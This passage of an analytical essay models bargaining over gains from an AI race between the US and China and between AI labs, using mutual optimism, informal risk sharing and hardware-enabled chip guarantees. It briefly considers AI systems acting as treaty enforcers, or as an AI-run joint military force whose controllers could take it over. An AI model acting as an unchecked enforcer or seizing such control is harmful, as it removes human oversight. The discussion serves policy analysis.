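The two companies were partly measuring different things. Anthropic's figure is about the share of work AI does, while Google DeepMind's October statement is about speed. A lead compounds only if AI speeds up progress, and AI can do a growing share of the work without speeding it up much if the remaining human steps or the wait for computing capacity limit the pace.

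So far there is little public evidence that an AI lead compounds. If it did, the leading lab should have pulled away, yet Anthropic took the record in June and lost it in September, and both Google and the best Chinese labs narrowed the gap during the year. Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of a change. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up research but caution that this is a single data point. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week after Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the top two on the index.

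A lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability. Epoch's frontier rose by six points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A seven-month lead was therefore a gap of about 3.5 points under the older trend and is about eight points now. The effect is much stronger in Gan's scenario, where the leading lab needs about 15 months to get through the first half of the takeoff period and only three for the second. A rival three months behind on the same path, about as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now, would be only halfway through when the leader finished.

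Whether a three-month lead gives a decisive advantage depends on what the leader could do in that time. It would win the race if it could disable the rival's program, but if it could only earn more money, the rival would catch up a little later and keep most of its power.

### From months of lead to odds of winning

A simple formula turns a lead into a win probability:

odds of winning = *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^(κ × months of lead)

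The number κ (kappa) sets how much each month of lead raises the leader's odds. In Gan's contest κ is 0.075, so each month raises the odds by about 8%. A seven-month lead gives odds of e^0.525, or 1.69 to 1, so *p* is about 0.63. In the two-power example, the surplus is then about 9,640 units out of 10,000, almost as much as in an even race. If κ were ten times as large, each month would more than double the odds. The same lead would then give a *p* of about 0.995, and the surplus would fall to about 470.

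Gan chose this κ to fit an assumed race between three labs for a commercial prize, and it may not suit two states competing for power. The company record gives another rough value of about 0.2, if a typical leader is 2.4 months ahead and still leads a year later 62% of the time. The evidence for this value is weak, because OpenAI's frequent leads explain that persistence and because topping an index is very different from winning the race. The table shows what each value of κ implies for Raschka's three months, Epoch's average of seven, and Epoch's widest gap of 14.

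| American lead | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | *p* = 0.56, surplus 9,770 | *p* = 0.65, surplus 9,590 | *p* = 0.90, surplus 5,840 |
| 7 months | *p* = 0.63, surplus 9,640 | *p* = 0.80, surplus 8,380 | *p* = 0.995, surplus 470 |
| 14 months | *p* = 0.74, surplus 9,070 | *p* = 0.94, surplus 4,100 | *p* > 0.999, surplus about 2 |

Whether China is three months behind or seven changes the surplus by only about 130 units if κ is low, but by more than 5,000 units, over half of the prize, if κ is high. An even split would suit both powers in the six cases where *p* is below about 0.925. Better benchmarks could settle how many months separate the two countries, but they would not show how much each month is worth.

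## Why parties may wait even when a deal would help both

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree that the United States is seven months ahead in AI. They may still disagree about how much the lead matters. American officials might use a κ of 0.2 and put their chance of winning at 0.80, while Chinese officials use 0.075 and put their own chance at 0.37. The two chances add up to 1.17, although only one side can win. This mutual optimism can make them put off a deal that would help both. They may also wait because the leader expects better terms later, or because each side is hiding something from the other.

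### How much optimism a deal can survive

How much a confident side dislikes risk determines whether it will accept an even split, which gives each side 5,000 units in the two-power example. With square-root utility, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 1 and a guaranteed 5,000 units is worth 70.7, so a side accepts if it puts its chance of winning at 0.70 or less. The table gives this limit for other utility functions, along with the surplus both sides would see in a deal if they were equally confident.

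| Utility | Highest confidence at which both accept an even split | Surplus if each puts its own chance at 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | None | None | None |
| Square root | 0.70 | 2,704 | None | None |
| Logarithmic | 0.92 | 9,498 | 6,830 | 2,038 |

If both sides are equally confident and reject an even split, at least one will reject any other split, because giving one side more leaves the other with even less.

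Two governments with logarithmic utility could each be 90% sure of winning and still both gain from a deal. If their utility is linear, a deal can't benefit both when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, unless it also saves them the cost of a fight. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100 and fighting costs each of them $20. A peaceful split can satisfy both as long as each is no more than 70% sure of winning. If both are certain of winning, each demands $80, and $100 isn't enough to meet both demands.

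Fearon gives three reasons why states might disagree about their chances. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric, war may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or each side may know things the other doesn't. Only the third is strictly rational, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. Disagreement over κ comes mostly from complexity. Officials could show each other every benchmark result they have and still disagree, so they would have to wait for events to settle the question or write terms that depend on those events.

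### Why lasting optimism need not cause delay

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) showed that optimism alone may not delay a deal. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar that loses 40% of its value each day they argue. One of them makes an offer each day, and each is certain of making all the remaining offers.

If tomorrow is the last day, each expects to make the final offer and take the whole dollar, which will then be worth 60 cents. Together they want 120 cents to settle today, so they wait. But if they have four days in all, they settle immediately. Working backwards shows why:

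1. **Day 4.** Each expects to take everything, which is now worth 21.6 cents.
2. **Day 3.** The dollar is worth 36 cents, but they would need 43.2 cents between them to give up waiting. They don't agree.
3. **Day 2.** The dollar is worth 60 cents, more than the 43.2 they need. Whoever makes the offer gives the other 21.6 cents and keeps 38.4.
4. **Day 1.** Each expects to make the next day's offer and get 38.4 cents. That comes to 76.8 cents, less than a dollar, so they agree.

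Each knows that the other will still be stubborn on day 3 and that they will lose a lot from the deadlock, so neither has much to gain from being in charge on day 2. Yildiz proved that if two parties both know they will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. Ali (2006) calls this result surprising and describes it as one about two-party bargaining.

The theorem offers limited reassurance about an AI race because it covers only optimism about one's share of a future agreement. Yildiz notes that parties may also be optimistic about what they can get without the other's consent, in which case they may wait no matter how stubborn the other side is. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage is in this position, since it would not need its rival's consent. The theorem fits two companies better if each will eventually need a license from the other.

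Yildiz's model also assumes that each side knows what the other believes. A more optimistic bargainer gets a larger share in the model, so if beliefs are private, both sides have a reason to look more confident than they are. They may delay agreement just to build a reputation for confidence.

### Waiting for events to change the other side's mind

Optimism delays agreement much longer when the parties expect to learn more while they wait. If an American negotiator believes that a seven-month lead is decisive, she should also believe that the next few years will prove it and that China will then accept American terms. Her Chinese counterpart expects the same years to prove the opposite. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) finds that two such parties always reach a deal on a particular date, and no earlier, and that both can work out that date at the start.

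Suppose each side initially expects to make 80% of the offers, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if it had watched ten earlier rounds. Each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1%. In the model, the two sides agree after 11 rounds, having lost about a tenth of the prize. They are still optimistic at that point, since the shares of future offers they expect to make add up to about 129%. By Yildiz's definition, their optimism would not become negligible until round 584. They settle because both now learn too slowly for either to gain by waiting to persuade the other. If their initial opinions had been as firm as 1,000 earlier rounds would have made them, they would have agreed at once, because neither would have hoped to change the other's mind.

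In AI, each major model release could be such a round. The rivals have made many releases since 2023, and someone who believes that leads compound can always say that the next release will show it.

Parties may wait for an event that will settle matters for a long time. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, give the example of two people who each expect to have three-quarters of the bargaining power after some future date, when the balance of power will stop changing. If waiting until then shrinks the prize by less than a third, each person values waiting at more than half of today's prize, so no split today can satisfy both. Simsek and Yildiz also cite a count of important laws passed between 1947 and 1990, in which the US Congress passed 25% fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after.

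In AI, the obvious event of this kind is a lead that rivals can no longer close. Optimistic rivals would put off a deal until someone had such a lead, and by then the loser would have nothing left to offer. The comparison with Congress fails here because a party that loses an election can still bargain over the next bill and run again in four years.

### Whether rational rivals can both expect to win

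Scholars of war have argued for decades about whether mutual optimism explains why bargaining fails. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon accepted that such a disagreement could eliminate every peaceful bargain but thought the explanation incomplete. If two governments disagree because each has secrets, they could avoid the war by sharing them, so something must be preventing them from doing so.

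*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence about who would win. In its example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. A 4 looks good enough to Alice at first. But Bob won't play with less than a 4 either, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie. Both therefore wait for a 5 or 6, and then a 5 can at best tie. Even two sixes would only tie, and both players would lose their fees, so nobody plays. Similarly, a government that sees its enemy preparing to fight should conclude that it has overrated its own chances.

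This result assumes that either side can impose a peaceful settlement. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that nobody can impose peace on an opponent who prefers war. In the model they defend, one state makes an offer without knowing how strong the other is. Suppose they dispute 100 units and a war would cost each of them 10. The second state would win 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so the least it will accept is 70 units if strong and 30 if weak. Suppose also that the first state thinks the two are equally likely. If it offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the other state is weak and gets a war worth 10 when the other state is strong, an average of 40, so it makes the lower offer and risks war. War breaks out in this model only when the first state is confident enough that its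 opponent is weak and the opponent is actually strong, so both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that in a wide range of models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends the older idea that mutual optimism can lead to war. A state may fight because it expects to win or because it cares so much about the dispute that it will fight anyway, and its enemy can't tell which. When Russia mobilized in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated, though Russian officials were arguably not confident of winning.

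An AI race is closer to Debs's account than to the dice game. Alice and Bob play only if both agree to, but companies and governments race unless they agree not to. A lab therefore learns little about its rival's strength from seeing it race, because the rival may expect to win, fear being dominated, or think its own AI would be safer. So both sides can stay optimistic for a long time.

### A leader who gains by holding out

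The earlier example with a *p* of 0.8 showed that a leader may want to wait even if both sides agree on the odds. It has more reason to wait if news could settle the race. Suppose the news is equally likely to move *p* to 0.6 or 1, and the two sides again have logarithmic utility and split the surplus evenly whenever they make a deal.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now, at *p* = 0.8 | 5,790 | 4,210 |
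| Sign later, if *p* falls to 0.6 | 5,110 | 4,890 |
| No deal, if *p* rises to 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Value of waiting (certainty equivalent) | 7,150 | 70 |

The United States therefore has a good reason to refuse an even split of the surplus today. But China would end up with almost nothing half the time, so waiting is worth only 70 units to it. It could offer the United States 7,500 units and keep 2,500. Any early deal that gives the United States between 7,150 and 9,930 units leaves both better off than waiting. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* makes the general point with the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach a deal whenever one would benefit them all. A laggard should therefore be able to offer a reluctant leader enough to agree.

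The more decisive the news might be, the more the leader needs beyond its half of the surplus. In the earlier example, where the news could only move *p* to 0.9 or 0.7, this extra amount was about 300 units. Here it is about 1,360.

Moderate optimism doesn't rule out a deal. If each side thinks there is a 75% chance that the news will favor it, the United States needs about 8,450 units and China about 590, which leaves almost 1,000 units. If each puts the chance at 90%, they need about 11,440 units between them, and nothing China could offer would be enough.

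### What blocks a generous offer in politics

The numbers favor a deal for both countries, but leaders in both would find it hard to defend publicly. China would have to give up more than 70% of the gains from AI while it still had a one-in-five chance of winning. An American president would have to explain why a rival that was losing should get a quarter of them.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models how this affects negotiations. A foreign power offers a country's leader a deal in exchange for policy concessions, and what the leader concedes affects whether voters then choose a dovish or a hawkish leader. In 2021, Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who had campaigned on demanding more sanctions relief in return for reviving the nuclear agreement. The negotiations and the American withdrawal from that agreement had strengthened the hardliners. A laggard's leaders might therefore lose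 office for making an offer that was good for their country, and their successors might ask for more.

Ortner (2017), in *A theory of political gridlock*, found that two parties may also stop making deals when an election is near and they are about equally popular. Simsek and Yildiz point out that such electoral worries matter only for issues that voters notice. Voters would notice an agreement to give China a share of American AI profits.

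Politics can also keep parties from dividing a prize that could otherwise be divided. Fearon notes that governments once bought and sold territory, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that nationalism made such bargains much harder. A dispute over who would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody proposed that the two candidates share it by alternating. Profits from AI are as easy to divide as any other money, but being first in AI may be hard to share, as the throne was.

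The Coase theorem also works badly for large groups whose members' interests are private. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies proposals that need everyone's consent when each person alone knows what the proposal is worth to them. Under mild conditions, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile proposal falls toward zero as the group grows. Two governments might manage to compensate each other, but an agreement that also needed the consent of every leading lab would give each lab a reason to overstate the compensation it needs.

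### What an offer gives away

A party that knows it is weak has the most reason to want insurance, so offering to share could look like an admission of weakness. How much the offer reveals depends on how risk-averse the parties are. If everyone had linear utility, only a party that thought its chance of winning was one half or less would propose an even split, and its rival would respond by demanding more. With logarithmic utility, even a party that was 90% sure of winning would propose an even split. The offer would then reveal very little, and a government worried about looking weak could point this out.

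Risk aversion also makes a party less likely to gamble on a low offer. Suppose China is making the offer and doesn't know whether the American probability of winning is 0.9 or 0.5, but American officials do. With logarithmic utility, the United States would accept a minimum of 3,981 units in the first case and 100 in the second, and China should offer the larger amount if it thinks the chance of the first case is above 6%. With square-root utility, which implies less risk aversion, the minimums are 8,118 and 2,550, and China should offer the larger amount only if that chance is above 57%. Private information is therefore much less likely to prevent a deal when the parties are highly risk-averse.

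Each side could show the other what it has, but it may not want to. Fearon observes that states exaggerate their strength to get better terms, so a rival has good reason to distrust any claim that comes without proof. But revealing a secret military capability for political gain can make it less effective in a war, a trade-off that Green and Long describe in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may not be able to counter it. A new way to break into a rival's computers doesn't meet the second condition, because the rival can fix the flaw as soon as it learns of it. A huge data center is safer to reveal, since knowing about it doesn't help a rival build one.

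### When ignorance helps and when it hurts

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether the world should want to know sooner who is ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Progress in AI is harder to track than missiles, which can be counted, because it is hidden in code and private data centers. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if rivals could watch each other's progress.

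This argument is about a different kind of ignorance from the case for early sharing, although it seems to contradict that case's advice that rivals make a deal while they are still ignorant. A deal works as insurance only if both sides are unsure who will win and know that they are unsure. Kreps is worried about governments that misjudge each other, some of which will be far too confident.

In the two-power example, disclosing that the true odds are 90 to 10 makes a deal easier only if both sides had been more than about 82% sure of winning. If each had been 90% sure, the disclosure would raise the surplus from 2,038 units to 6,016. If both had thought the race was even, it would shrink the surplus.

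Kreps recognizes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She suggests small steps, such as publishing evaluations and tracking computing capacity and energy use. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why even these steps may be hard to agree on. Military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, so checking on either means looking into a rival's military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller adds that even mistaken beliefs can be dangerous, because a state may attack if it fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon.

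Miles Brundage objects to speeding up, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. He also expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which makes a long period of ambiguity look like the main problem. On Brundage's timeline, that period would be short anyway, and speeding up would leave even less time to negotiate a sharing agreement before the winner was known.

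## How much sharing can survive without an outside enforcer

The winner of the race has to hand over part of the gains when it no longer needs insurance, and if the winner is a country, no court can make it pay. Economists have studied a similar problem in poor villages, where families help each other after bad harvests without contracts or courts. Their models show how much a party will pay voluntarily and how that amount depends on whether its luck might change.

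### What keeps the leader paying

In the earlier example, two companies have square-root utility, and one earns 100 units while the other earns 25. Suppose now that this happens every year, with a new coin toss each year to decide which company leads. Without sharing, each company's utility is 10 in years when it leads and 5 in years when it doesn't, an average of 7.5. With full sharing, each company gets 62.5 units every year, which gives it a utility of 7.91.

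The leader can always refuse to pay. The models usually assume that sharing then ends for good, so the leader pays only if it meets this participation constraint:

(utility of sharing now) + δ × (value of a future with sharing) ≥ (utility of keeping everything now) + δ × (value of a future without sharing)

The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a company puts on next year's utility compared with this year's. By refusing to pay, the leader gains 10 − 7.91 = 2.09 this year and loses an average of 7.91 − 7.5 = 0.41 in every later year. The later losses are worth 0.41 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which is more than the gain if δ is above about 0.84. That corresponds to a discount rate of about 19% a year, so many companies would be patient enough to keep paying.

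Less patient companies can still share part of their income. If δ is 0.75, the leader won't pay the 37.5 units that an even split requires, but it will pay about 17, which leaves it with 83 and the other company with 42. Partial sharing is still possible because the first units transferred add the most to the companies' combined utility. The first unit lowers the leader's utility by 0.05 points and raises the other company's by 0.1, whereas the last unit before an even split lowers the leader's utility by as much as it raises the other company's. Sharing stops completely only when δ is below two-thirds.

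In *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) worked out the best arrangement two households can sustain in this way. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) found that people who are patient enough should end up sharing risk fully in the long run, while the best arrangement for less patient people always leaves some risk unshared.

### How the shares should change over time

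*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) derives a rule for adjusting such a deal. In its model, a firm and a worker agree on a wage, but either can walk away and use the open market, where wages go up and down. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages that both would accept. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside that range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

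*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) extended the rule to households that share risk. A household that has a very good year gets a larger share, just enough to keep it from leaving, and keeps that share until another household would otherwise leave. Help therefore works partly like a loan, since a household that gives more today can expect more later. Coate and Ravallion's arrangement doesn't take past transfers into account, so it supports less sharing.

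*The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, applies similar reasoning to two political parties whose strength varies. The party in power decides how to divide the gains, and its share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power. Supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise. The example of the two companies shows how this might happen. Suppose a law guaranteed 50 of the 125 units to whichever company was behind. Each company would then have less to lose if their agreement ended, so full sharing would require a δ of 0.95 instead of 0.84.

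### How well the models fit real villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on six years of data from 106 households in three villages in southern India. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of village consumption changed 28% as much in one village, and 12% and 13% as much in the other two. If the villagers had insured each other fully, these figures would have been zero.

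When Ligon and colleagues fitted their model to changes in consumption, it predicted responses of about 13% in all three villages. This was very close to the actual response in two villages but less than half of it in the third. The model also matched consumption better than models with full insurance or no insurance. But it could not explain both the changes in consumption and the differences between households. The version that best predicted the changes also predicted far more inequality than the villages had.

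However, Kinnan (2022), in *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages*, found that hidden income was a better explanation than broken promises for why villagers did not fully insure one another. If this is also true of AI, a leader might keep its promise to pay 5% of its profits but report only half of them.

### When the lead lasts

A farmer who has a good harvest this year may well have a bad one next year. An AI company or country that is ahead is more likely to stay ahead, so it can expect to pay for longer before it gets anything back. If the leader keeps its lead each year with probability *q*, full sharing between the two companies requires:

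δ ≥ 2.09 / (2.5 − 0.41 × (2*q* − 1))

The table also shows the result when incomes are 10,000 units and 1, as in the two-power example, and both sides have logarithmic utility.

| Chance that the leader stays ahead next year | δ needed for any sharing (100 and 25) | δ needed for full sharing (100 and 25) | δ needed for full sharing (10,000 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
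| 99% | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| 100% | Never | Never | Never |

A bigger prize does not by itself make sharing harder. When the lead might change hands, even a very impatient leader is willing to share because it fears falling to 1 unit. But a leader that is certain to stay ahead will never need help, so no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile.

The record since 2023 suggests that companies are nearer the top of the table than countries are. If the leading company still leads a year later 62% of the time, as it does on Epoch's index, two companies would need a δ of about 0.87 to share fully. An American lab has led the best Chinese one for the whole period, which could mean that the lead is permanent. But a lead with a 10% chance of changing hands each year would also have about a two-in-three chance of lasting that long.

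A decisive strategic advantage belongs in the last row. Its holder will pay no more each year than it would lose by refusing. Ligon and colleagues tried to estimate the penalty for villagers who break a promise, who may face disapproval or a scolding from the village council. One set of estimates put the penalty at 12 to 21% of consumption every year, and another close to zero. If other countries could impose sanctions that cost a permanent leader 12% of its income, it might pay them up to 12%. A country that could take nearly everything from its rivals would not have to fear such sanctions.

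The prospect of a permanent lead can also undermine sharing before anyone has one. Suppose both companies have a δ of 0.95 and toss a coin for the lead each year, but in any year one of them might also pull ahead for good and stop paying. They can't sustain full sharing if the chance of that is more than about 12% a year, or any sharing if it is more than about 30%.

An enforcement device therefore has to prevent a permanent lead, or else create a penalty beforehand that the eventual winner cannot remove.

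### Growing together under mutual threat

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that rivals could prevent a permanent lead by growing in proportion to each other. Each side would retaliate against small violations before they grew large. This would work only if each can see the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

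The SALT and START treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on similar monitoring, using satellites and, later, on-site inspections. Satellites can also detect large data centers but not better training methods, so a state that found a better method and kept it secret could pull ahead without any visible change to its buildings. The United States and China have no inspection system for AI.

Rivals could also deliberately stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could attack and then shelter from the response. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version for AI called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If each state can disable the other's AI projects, a state that tries to gain a decisive advantage can expect sabotage.

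The threat to attack a rival's computers works only if each state knows where the most important ones are and how close that rival is to a breakthrough. A state could defeat the threat by hiding or dispersing its computers, or by defending them so well that an attack would fail. Major powers already have the missiles and hackers to carry out an attack, but no treaty specifies what would justify one.

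Sabotage is much better suited to stopping a breakaway than to collecting a debt. If a leader had promised 5% of its gains and paid 3%, a threat to attack its data centers over such a small violation would be hard to believe, because the attack would destroy some of the income that both sides wanted to share and might start a war.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

A treaty could also rely on the AI chips themselves. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from doing forbidden work. If anyone tampered with the device, it would disable itself. In April 2025 this was still a proposal, although commercial security chips already had some of the features. Aarne and Petrie doubt that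 these security chips could withstand a determined government, because they were designed for lower stakes and under pressure to release products quickly.

The most useful application for a sharing agreement may be access to AI models. A leader could install its best model on a rival's chips so that the rival could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader also could not take the model back, which would fix the main weakness of sharing access. But the rival would still depend on the leader for next year's model. A chip could in principle block a new model from running until the owner had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to do without a trusted third party.

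They also suggest that each group of states could be able to disable much of the others' computing capacity by refusing to renew the licences the chips need to operate. A group that fell behind could use this power to demand a slower race or a share of the technology. It would be a gentler threat than sabotage, and the two sides could reverse the shutdown after settling the dispute.

To trust the system, inspectors would have to follow chips from the factory to the data center and look for stockpiles of unregistered ones. They could also closely examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time; with 5,000, it would do so over 99% of the time. Random checks would therefore work well against a state that needed thousands of chips to train a model in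 secret, but they would do little against one that wanted to steal a model, because a single compromised device might be enough.

The chips' designers could cheat too. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a rival would worry about similar weaknesses in the chips. One answer is to put two security processors in every device, each made by a different bloc, and have the device lock if the processors' results don't match.

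Aarne and Petrie think agreements would probably be more stable if chips only reported violations than if they enforced the rules. If one state found a way around enforcement on its own chips, its rivals' chips would still restrict them while it pulled ahead. With chips that only report, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation.

### Whether the leader would join

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when two powers would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each power and winning a race is worth *W*, while losing and a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let *c* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the power that breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither power gains by breaking it as long as:

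*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 0.74. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to about 0.56. In the two-power example, winning is worth 4 and an even split 3.70, so *W* is only 1.08. Even with no risk of catastrophe, the agreement would be stable up to a *p* of about 0.92, the same limit the example gave for an even split.

The same condition shows whether a power already ahead would join in the first place. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But with the values in their main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, slightly more than joining. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the laggard offered it better than equal terms.

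The model also overstates how stable agreements are because it treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on *p* in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

A leader would probably prefer a narrower promise, such as not using AI to undermine other states' nuclear weapons. It could then keep most of its economic gains, and its rivals would still have a way to punish it. The promise would be very hard to verify, because new technologies might threaten those weapons in ways that nobody had foreseen. By the time such a threat appeared, the rivals might be too far behind to bargain for anything better.

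### AI systems as enforcers

A government could commit itself by handing control to an AI system that would carry out the agreement even if the government later changed its mind. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear retaliation. An AI system could be more precise, answering a small violation with a small punishment. Alternatively, each country could install a system that would damage that country if it broke the deal.

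The rival would have to verify what the system would do by inspecting how its builders trained it and what it controls. The owner could defeat the system by secretly retraining it or by building new forces outside its control. No government has announced such a system. A government that installed one would also have to accept the risk of it punishing a violation that had not happened.

The two powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as a military force run by AI systems that both had helped design. In the past, a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been a tempting target for takeover. The paper suggests that AI could reduce this danger, because both sides could check the enforcer's motives and make them tamper-proof. The technology for this is untested and would have to work very well. The enforcer would also need continual upgrades to stay stronger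 than both powers as they grew, and whoever controlled the upgrades could gradually take it over.

A more familiar approach is for rivals to become dependent on each other. European countries gradually merged their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. A joint AI project would create a similar dependence. Countries already depend on each other for the most advanced chips because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, no single country has the whole supply chain. A leader that broke an agreement could lose access to parts or machines it needed. This penalty would disappear if the leader learned to make everything itself, and advanced AI might help it do so.

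### Paying in advance

The parties could also hand over assets before they know who will lead. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, models an insurer that collects a deposit from a customer at the start of each period. A customer who has a good period and refuses to pay loses the deposit, so refusing is less tempting.

For the two companies with a δ of 0.75, a yearly deposit of about 17 units each would be enough to sustain full sharing. If each deposited 25 units, the most it could be sure of having, the δ needed for full sharing would fall from 0.84 to 0.65. The company that was behind would get its deposit back along with its payment.

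Karaivanov found that deposits don't help at all if income is hidden. Each company pays the same deposit whether it later has a good year or a bad one, so the deposit doesn't change what a successful company gains by claiming it did badly. Outsiders would still need a reliable way to measure profits.

Escrow services already exist, and software can now hold deposits and release them automatically, though it still depends on a trustworthy report of outside events. The larger problem for an AI agreement is that the deposits would be too small. In the two-power example, even if both sides deposited everything they have today, the loser would receive only 20 units, compared with 500 under the 5% floor.

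Advance payment works better with assets that gain value as the winner prospers, such as shares in its companies, or assets the loser can use without the winner's help, such as chips in its own territory. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could disable the chips as easily as cancel the shares.

### Courts, charters and companies that outgrow them

Companies can rely on courts if the law recognizes their agreement, which may depend on how the new wealth arrives. If governments auction a valuable new resource, as the United States did with radio frequencies, companies could put today's money in escrow, because it would buy a share of the resource later. If the wealth arrives as a windfall instead, the agreement would depend on promises of future income, which courts may not enforce. A private arbitrator could decide who owed what, but it couldn't seize anything.

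Even if the contract is valid, the winner could ask a court to release it from the deal. Courts sometimes do so when one side signed under duress, there was a serious mistake, or the terms were extremely unfair. Poor judgment alone isn't normally enough. But a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to spend years arguing these exceptions in court.

A company could also write the promise into its charter, the document that sets out its purpose and rules. This binds new managers, but shareholders and directors can usually vote to change the charter. A rival would be safer if it held a special class of shares whose owners had to approve any change, though the rival would still need a court to enforce that right.

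Damages are a better deterrent than fines for a company that grows enormously. A fixed fine of $10 billion might deter a company today but not after an AI breakthrough, whereas the amount owed under an order to hand over the missing share, with interest, grows with the company's profits.

A court order to pay works only if the government is willing to enforce it. Even a company with no army might escape payment if the government relied on its AI for defence, tax revenue or the daily work of its ministries. Seizing the company's assets could then hurt the government more than ignoring the debt, especially if the money was owed to a foreign rival. Companies that want an enforceable agreement therefore have good reason to transfer shares when they sign it, because rivals that already own part of the winner don't have to persuade a government to collect a debt from it.

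## How early terms are renegotiated once the leader is known

Suppose the United States and China agree to split 10,000 units evenly, and the United States then wins the race. Any new split would take units from one country and give them to the other, so China has no reason to accept less than its 5,000. A simple division of the gains is therefore safe if changes need both countries' consent, however much the winner regrets it.

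The agreement stops being safe if the winner can threaten to break it. Suppose the United States wins and owes China 5,000 units, and a breach would cost the United States 800 units in lost trade and leave China with almost nothing. The United States would come out 4,200 units ahead by refusing to pay, so China should believe the threat. But both countries would be better off if the United States paid something under 800 units and kept the trade. China's share would then fall from 5,000 units to 800 at most, or to about 400 if the two countries split the savings equally. They might both sign a treaty amendment with the new terms, which would make the change look voluntary.

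An early agreement can be worth signing even if both countries expect to renegotiate it once the leader is known. If renegotiation would leave the winner with 9,600 units and the loser with 400, a country with even odds of winning would value the agreement as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 1,960 units. That compares with 5,000 units for an agreement certain to hold and 100 for no agreement.

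### Terms that both sides want to drop

Both sides can agree to drop some terms without any threat, because both gain from doing so. Terms meant to reward effort are vulnerable to this once the effort is over.

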